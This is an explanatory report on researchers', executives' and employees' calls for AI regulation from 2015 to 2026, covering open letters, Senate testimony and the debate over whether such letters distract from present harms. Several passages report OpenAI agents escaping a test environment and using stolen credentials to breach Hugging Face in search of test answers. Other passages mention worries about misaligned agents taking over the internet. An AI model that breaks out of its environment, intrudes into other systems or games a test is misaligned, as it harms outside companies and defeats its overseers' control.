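# Calls by Researchers and Industry for AI Safety Regulation since 2022

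## Who has called for AI regulation, and what changed in 2022?

Many of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments to restrain their industry. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of those companies and their rivals asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and a leading advocate of fast progress, said that month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face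 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He said this after OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

Employees of frontier AI labs said "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country keeps companies from simply slowing down on their own, in an open letter that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the signers want an outside party to check that everyone slows down together. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests instead of the public's, though both explanations could be true of the same company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company's lobbying for regulation draws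 accusations of regulatory capture, "hype" and "doomerism".

Calls for AI regulation have a partial precedent in 1945, when scientists on the US atomic bomb project argued against an atomic attack on Japan without warning, first in the Franck Report and then in a petition by the physicist Leo Szilárd. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalled both documents in the month of the first big AI letter after ChatGPT. Unlike most of today's AI developers, who work for competing private companies, the bomb scientists worked for the government they petitioned.

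### Who makes the appeals, and in what form

Academic scientists give the appeals most of their authority, and a few of them have signed repeatedly. Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the field's standard textbook. All three signed a research letter in 2015, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023 and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in 2025, and all three endorsed a letter by AI company employees in 2024. Because of this overlap, the number of appeals overstates how many independent judgments they represent.

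Company leaders have knowledge of what their systems can do and a commercial stake in the rules. They have never all agreed. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out at the time. Meta's chief scientist did sign in 2026, when Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

Employees also have inside knowledge, but less control over what happens to it. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a good deal about the dangers of their systems and are not required to tell the public. Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names. Employee letters do not show what a whole workforce thinks. In a rough count that thezvi reproduced on the first evening of the July 2026 statement, its signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's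 AI staff, with senior people over-represented.

Campaign organisations draft most of the letters and collect the signatures. The most active is the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, which organised the 2015 letter, the call for a pause in March 2023 and the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It has also co-written letters, including one on AI licensing with the youth group Encode Justice. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote the one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Two more nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the 2026 employees' statement, according to Rooprai of Reuters.

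Concern also extends to public figures outside the field. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) lists Prince Harry, businessman Richard Branson and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon among more than 700 early signers of the superintelligence statement.

Opponents of new restrictions have also written open letters. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI later signed the letter, the same summer its chief scientist signed the employees' statement.

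An open letter can list many policies, but each one gives somebody a reason not to sign. The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* to one sentence to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others shared their concern. But such brevity makes a statement vague. When the superintelligence statement appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it gave no details on how a ban would work. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* recounts the exchange. Ball had joined OpenAI by July 2026, and he signed the employees' statement, which is hardly more detailed but asks only for preparation.

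Executives tend to call for regulation in testimony and essays, where they can speak at length. Altman and Amodei both testified to the US Senate in 2023. Amodei has since turned to essays. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended one of them more for its remedies than its warnings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July 2026 proposing a standards body that would test new models before their broad release. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) covers the essay alongside a statement from the same month in which economists asked for stronger regulation.

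Companies also publish their own policy positions. *Lab Statements on AI Governance* (Wei, Moulange and colleagues) collected those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found support for independent evaluations throughout a system's life. OpenAI went further in June 2026 with a blueprint for a US federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examined provision by provision.

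Common Dreams reported in *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* that two dozen experts released a consensus paper shortly before the British government's 2023 AI safety summit. The paper set out an argument and recommendations that the group agreed on.

Endorsing a particular bill commits a company more than a general call for regulation does, because a bill contains specific duties and has opponents who will remember the endorsement. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic has backed state bills in California, New York and Illinois.

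### Before ChatGPT: research and self-restraint

The first large appeal came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists over 70 scientists among the first signers. Thousands more followed, including Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI.

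The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommended more research into making AI systems reliable and useful to society, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document divided the technical work into four problems: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security (protection against attackers), and control (whether people can still correct a system that they got wrong). The letter made no request to any government and mentioned law only as one of the academic disciplines that ought to contribute.

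A private donor could meet such a request, and within days Musk gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The letter's mild call for research also helped it attract signers who disagreed about AI's risks. Some thought that very capable AI might threaten humanity's survival, while others, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, thought that press coverage of such fears was damaging the field's reputation.

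A second conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles, which about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers signed. CSER (2017) described the meeting as a sequel to Puerto Rico. Several of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) anticipate the arguments of the 2020s. Under Principle 5, teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves at a rapidly increasing rate. The principles do not specify who would impose those measures or what would happen to a company that ignored them. They call for "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers, and list the updating of legal systems as a question for research.

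### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. By January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, according to Murray (2023) of the University of California, Irvine. In February a Microsoft chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

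The signers of 2015 wrote about systems that recognised speech or classified images, and could only guess at what would come later. By March 2023 the public was using a general-purpose system every day, and several companies were competing to build the next one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the earlier Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care, and objects that "this level of planning and management is not happening". Its signers thought self-restraint had failed, so they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop by themselves.

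Many of the people who called for AI regulation after ChatGPT's release had already been organising around their concerns for eight years. In 2023 they gained an audience, though not a very receptive one. Amodei recalls that most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. He says Anthropic decided to press for disclosure first because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the serious risks would take. He asked for binding controls only in 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security. Altman had asked for licences in 2023.

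### The harms that signers fear

Misuse is when a person uses AI to do damage, such as by breaking into a power company's computers or designing a biological weapon. The fear is that a capable model gives an amateur the skills of an expert.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It usually starts from misalignment, a gap between what developers intended and what the system pursues. Many signers worry about misalignment combined with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, perhaps faster than people can check the results. The most extreme concern is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people.

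The July 2026 incident at OpenAI was a small, real example of the near end of this range. According to Nolan, two models broke out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own. Nobody had told the models to attack anyone, which is why the episode alarmed people who had found such scenarios far-fetched.

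Economic disruption mostly means lasting job losses. Amodei argues that AI could replace human thinking more broadly and quickly than earlier machines did, leaving displaced workers fewer other jobs to move to. He also fears that AI could concentrate power, because an army of autonomous drones might not refuse an unlawful order as soldiers can. Other appeals focus on the companies instead. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a coalition released in March 2026, warned of power gathering in "unaccountable institutions".

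AI also causes harm already. A hiring program can treat one group of applicants worse than another, and scammers can use a cloned voice to talk a pensioner out of her savings. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists impersonation and sexual images of children among the things governments might forbid. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists entrenched inequality alongside human extinction. Grouping these risks helps build a coalition, but they need different laws. For example, a safety test for the largest models will not catch a voice-cloning scam.

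### Terms and main appeals

Most of the appeals concern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the companies that build it. Some concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

The proposals differ in how strictly they bind companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. A transparency rule legally requires a company to publish safety plans, report incidents or disclose test results, but lets it proceed without permission. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases certain models. To spare small developers, lawmakers can apply transparency or licensing rules only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An embedded evaluator is an outside safety tester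 who has access to a company similar to an employee's.

A red line is a capability or use of AI that would be forbidden everywhere. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing AI above some level of capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains, without fully halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Thezvi credits the choice of "pacing" over "pause" with helping the 2026 statement attract so many signers. In the United States, any state AI rule faces the threat of preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

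The table lists the main appeals in chronological order. All but one call for action by governments or the world at large. The exception is the 2024 appeal, in which employees addressed their own companies. The last row is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

| Date | Appeal | Who made it | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute, with researchers and technology executives | Six months or more without training systems beyond GPT-4 |
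| May 2023 | Senate testimony | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety, with scientists and company heads | Treat extinction risk as a global priority |
| October 2023 | Paper before the UK summit | Two dozen AI experts | Address present harms and prepare for new risks |
| June 2024 | Right to Warn letter | Thirteen current and former AI company employees | Freedom to voice safety concerns |
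| September 2025 | Red lines call | More than 300 prominent figures | An international agreement by the end of 2026 |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute, with scientists and public figures | A ban until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| June 2026 | Federal blueprint | OpenAI | A US framework for the most capable systems |
| June 2026 | Essay on AI policy | Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory outside tests, and government power to block releases |
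| July 2026 | Essay on standards | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A body that tests models before broad release |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | More than 1,200 AI company employees | US support for tools to pace AI development |
| September 2026 | Essay on pacing | Amodei, Anthropic | Slower gains in capability |
| November 2026 | Second essay on pacing | Amodei, Anthropic | Legislation on principles that he sets out |

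## What did the two open letters of 2023 ask for?

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March 2023 called for measures ranging from a halt in training to new liability rules. The Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, published two months later, was one sentence long and proposed no policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement but not the pause letter.

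### The pause letter, clause by clause

The main request was that every AI lab immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the long computation that produces a new model, so a company that complied could have kept selling and improving its existing models. The Future of Life Institute wanted AI development in general to continue and called the pause "merely a stepping back from the dangerous race". Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the request concerned only "a very small pool of actors".

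The letter gave no measure of "more powerful". Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained about this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute's staff suggested halting training runs above some threshold of total computation, but named no figure. Outsiders could only estimate where GPT-4 would fall, because OpenAI had stopped publishing how its models worked. Altman also thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the company with the leading model might have complied with the first months of a halt without changing its plans.

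The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". The institute's staff believed that the labs would like a pause, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the competitive pressure to keep going. But nobody had a way to check such a commitment. An inspector would need to know who owned the largest clusters of chips and what was running on them, and the letter's drafters still wanted governments to start tracking those clusters.

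If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". This one-sentence request does not specify which governments should act, under what law or for how long.

The pause letter also asked AI labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. Systems that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, it claims ample legal precedent for this standard and cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's test is much easier to pass. Most cars pose no unreasonable risk, but few engineers would call one safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter would have moved the burden of proof onto developers, who would have to justify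 their confidence in a powerful system before building it, and do so more thoroughly the larger its possible effects. In support, it quoted OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important "at some point" and replied that "that point is now".

Alongside the pause, developers were to work with policymakers on at least seven measures:

- new regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and tracking of large pools of computing power
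- watermarks and other methods for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The institute's staff conceded that enacting all of this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" but hoped that a pause would help focus political will. In April they published a separate paper of policy recommendations.

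### How one sentence brought in the company heads

Signers of the Statement on AI Risk, published on 30 May 2023, agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies, and thought that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message.

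Several people who had objected to the pause letter signed the one-sentence statement in May. One was Hinton, who had argued that if research stopped in America it would happen in China, according to Fortune (2023). Another was Bill Gates, whom Fortune also counted among the letter's critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, signed too, as Sullivan of Fast Company noted. He had complained that the pause letter did not go far enough and wanted an indefinite halt. He and Altman probably would not have signed the same policy proposal in 2023.

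The head of an AI company who signed the pause letter was calling for a stop to his own main project. The one-sentence May statement required no change in his company's work and left him free to promote his own remedies. Altman, for example, could sign it without giving up the proposal he and two colleagues had made a week earlier for an international agency modelled on the one that monitors nuclear energy.

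Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. His centre first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big labs, where employees began to sign. Some critics thought the statement was a publicity stunt. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this was "demonstrably false", because researchers had held these fears for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In his testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said the company heads were desperate for somebody to "defuse the race", though he thought they mostly did not believe that anyone could.

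DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement did not explain how the danger might arise, what would reduce it or who should be responsible. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is also one sentence long, but it calls for a ban.

### Signatures and organisers

The pause letter had more than 1,100 signers when it became public. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Members of the public could add their names on the institute's website, which now shows 31,810 signatures. Some accounts from spring 2023 give more than 50,000, possibly because they count names that the institute never verified.

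Someone shared the pause letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, these included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. Its initial list was much shorter, with about 350 executives, researchers and engineers, but more reliable. Its signatories also included people at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is of some interest because critics of a pause often brought up China.

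The Future of Life Institute's funding caused more suspicion than the fake names did. The Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, and Musk had left OpenAI on poor terms in 2018. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told Reuters that he found it "quite hilarious" when people accused Musk of trying to slow a competitor, and said that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and everyone else first saw the text when the institute invited them to sign.

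### What the pause letter's signers expected

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses, 21 in conversation and 16 in writing. The respondents lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

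Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Several disagreed with the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but he expected the letter to have a large public impact. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

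They all believed that companies were releasing AI too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who studies the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to influence governments. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Still others wanted the public to pay attention, including James Koppel, who worries most about extinction and would have done a lot to persuade even one person.

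The sample is small and lopsided. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not take part, the MIT signers had extra weight, and the paper is coursework without peer review. It cannot be used to estimate what share of the 30,000 signers believed in a pause. Still, the participants were early, expert signers whose names gave the letter its credibility, and even they mostly used it to send a general warning. Tegmark also told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working towards more powerful models. The signers often already agreed with critics who called the pause unrealistic.

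### Did the letters distract from present harms?

The pause letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes a product sound like a being with its own will, and so shifts responsibility away from the company that built it. They also blamed longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for drawing concern away from people AI already harms. Their examples include workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take without payment, and immigrants facing automated border controls.

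They also wanted regulation, but a different kind, which would require companies to label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and be accountable for their products' outputs. They wanted the people most affected to have a say. They agreed with the letter on some points. They supported watermarking, which they had proposed themselves, and did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide society's future.

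Their charge that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" is overstated. The letter mentions propaganda, automated jobs and the power of technology executives, and its drafters asked for liability and audits, which would apply to biased hiring software as well as to superintelligence. But it doesn't mention exploited workers or stolen data, and its most memorable lines are about minds that might replace us. The institute's staff replied in their FAQ that they also cared about discrimination and misinformation, and listed laws on such harms that they had supported.

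Many of the signers had the same worries as Gebru and her colleagues. Struckman and Kupiec found that a large majority of their respondents did not foresee an apocalypse. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in poor countries, and others feared scams, job losses and the power of a few companies. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps agree on a good deal despite their quarrel, since both distrust the companies and back many of the same policies. The paper attributes the dispute to the camps' different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. People who put that chance near zero will see time spent on it as wasted.

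The distraction objection came back after the May statement. An editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly article on how the public debates risk, discusses the editorial at length. The objection includes a testable claim about psychology, that people who hear about extinction care less about bias or misinformation.

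*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. A control group read nothing, and every other participant read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

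As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction objection were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how those ratings changed. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large arising by chance, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

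| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
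| Their impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of these changes is statistically significant, and it counts against the objection, because people who read about extinction became slightly more worried about immediate harms. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the objection and narrowly misses significance, but it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

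This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers care less about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate every risk highly, whereas a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a regulator has a limited budget. The objection, as Bristow and colleagues describe it, is about competition for funding, talent and regulators' attention, which no survey of the public can measure. Measuring it would require comparing what legislators worked on before and after the letters, and guessing what they would have done otherwise. The experiments also took place in 2024, when even the control group had probably been hearing about AI doom for a year.

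### LeCun, Ng and the case against any pause

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, also opposed the pause, but because they thought the feared systems were too far away to regulate. In an online conversation in April 2023, transcribed in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun had no doubt that machines would match human intelligence in the next few decades, but he compared safety work on them to designing seatbelts before anyone has built a car. He argued that chatbots seem clever because they are fluent, but understand very little of the world. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that by June he was calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

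LeCun mainly argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. He called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and recalled that the Ottoman Empire had restricted the printing press and become an intellectual backwater. But later in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work as product development, not research. By his own account, then, a pause on OpenAI's next model would have delayed a product. He could still object to the timing, since the letter's drafters wanted to stop a model before anyone had trained it, while LeCun wanted regulators to step in when a small trial revealed real harm, which is how cars and aircraft became safe.

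The main disagreement is whether AI will allow the same approach. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that engineers normally release something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there may be a future where "you only have one shot at getting something right".

Ng's objections were more practical. He thought better models would help many people, and he saw little use in a six-month break from work that might take fifty years. He did not see how competing labs and countries could carry out a pause, and he thought a law requiring one would be "really terrible innovation policy". He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, all of which the letter had also requested in some form. He also rejected the letter's favoured precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed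 on limits for experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng said that nobody could call back an engineered virus if it escaped, but governments can make a company switch off its servers. He considered an AI escape implausible "for decades or maybe centuries".

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face a little over three years later. The break-in was far from the takeover Ng had in mind, and LeCun could fairly count it as a small harm that people caught and corrected. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of AI agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet.

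Others liked the aim of a pause but doubted that anyone could bring one about. According to Fortune, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it "a collective action problem" and guessed that the organisers had meant to start a conversation. The institute's staff answered Hinton's worry about China by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. That may be true, but it would not hold for the much longer time they admitted their governance measures would take.

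### No company paused

Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that, six months after the pause letter, companies had only sped up. Tegmark blamed a "race to the bottom". His colleague Anthony Aguirre complained in a press release from the Future of Life Institute (2023) that companies admitted to massive risks but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," he said. The institute now concentrated on lawmakers, asking them to require registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences that a developer could get only by proving its system safe.

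Musk, the letter's most famous signer, had not thought that anyone would agree to a pause. He had asked other companies to pause for six months, but in July 2023, before that period ended, he launched his own AI company, xAI. Time reports that Hendrycks, who had organised the extinction statement, became its safety adviser. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, had signed that statement. Their roles at xAI did not contradict the statement, which did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

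On the letter's first anniversary, the institute acknowledged that there had been no pause. Writing in the institute's newsletter, Akhil pointed instead to an "unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) still described the race as out of control and unregulated.

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower progress, Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then". He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argued, show in detail how AI goes wrong, and another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is less persuasive about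 the rest of the letter, because legislators did not need a more capable model to start writing rules on audits and liability.

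## What did executives and scientists ask of the US government in 2023?

Within two months of the pause letter in 2023, a US Senate subcommittee was asking AI executives and scientists which laws they recommended. Most wanted a new agency to license the most powerful models. President Joe Biden acted on their milder requests, chiefly for testing and reporting, but Congress never required licences. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025.

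### How testimony differs from a letter

Unlike the signatories of an open letter, witnesses at a hearing testify under oath and can be asked what they mean. On 16 May 2023 the subcommittee heard from Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and longstanding critic of AI methods. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them to name two or three reforms in plain English. The transcript, published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows him repeatedly interrupting Montgomery for specifics. When she called for transparency he asked what she meant by it, when she mentioned governance he asked "by whom?", and when she mentioned rules he asked which ones.

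At a second hearing in July, the questions also covered a witness's financial interests. Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked Amodei what share of Anthropic belonged to Google. Amodei did not remember exactly. Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10% of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

But each senator had only seven minutes at a time, and many had other concerns. In May, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee spent most of her time discussing AI-generated songs in the style of the country singer Garth Brooks.

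### Licences, drug-style reviews or rules for uses

Altman told Kennedy that he would form an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers who broke safety standards. Those standards would include specific tests that a model had to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He also wanted independent experts to audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

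Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman which models a law should cover. Altman said the easiest way to define them was by the amount of computation used in training, although the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define them by what they could do. He offered to send Ossoff a list of capabilities later but, when pressed, suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. This method is more closely tied to the danger, but it is awkward for licensing the training of a model, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before training it.

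Altman wanted a licensing agency for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and did not think the models of 2023 needed one. The rule might therefore have affected OpenAI little at first, although he said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, not on start-ups or open-source projects.

Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for new drugs. A developer would have to argue that its product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check the argument. He also asked for an agency that could recall products already in use, and for public money to make AI more trustworthy. Marcus had signed the pause letter but told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He was less worried about research than about companies giving a new system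 to 100 million people without outside review.

Montgomery disagreed with both men about what to regulate. IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. A company using AI for something risky would have to assess its effects and test it for bias, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. Asked whether the US needed an AI agency, she said, "I don't think so", arguing that existing regulators could act sooner. She then agreed with Senator Chris Coons that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. She later answered "Oh, absolutely" when Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

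Senator Mazie Hirono found a weakness in IBM's use-based approach to regulation. The same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker cannot say in advance how people will use it. Use-based rules work better for a program that only screens job applicants.

Several people at the hearing worried that a new agency would serve the industry. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players" could follow them. Hawley said that federal agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they oversee, and proposed letting people sue AI developers instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, favoured an agency but told the witnesses that "you guys will run circles around" it unless it had enough money and scientific expertise.

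### Amodei, Bengio and Russell in July

The Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year on 25 July, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, and Blumenthal wanted them to help turn general principles into "real laws, enforceable laws". The Senate Judiciary Committee's second transcript titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records their answers.

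Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months studying the danger with biosecurity experts. It found that AI tools could already supply some of the specialised knowledge that an attacker would lack, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected that in two or three years they might supply all of it. He asked the government to do three things:

- protect the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the security of finished models, so that America kept its lead and dangerous tools stayed out of the wrong hands
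- require new models to pass safety tests before public release, some of them run by outside bodies and government security experts
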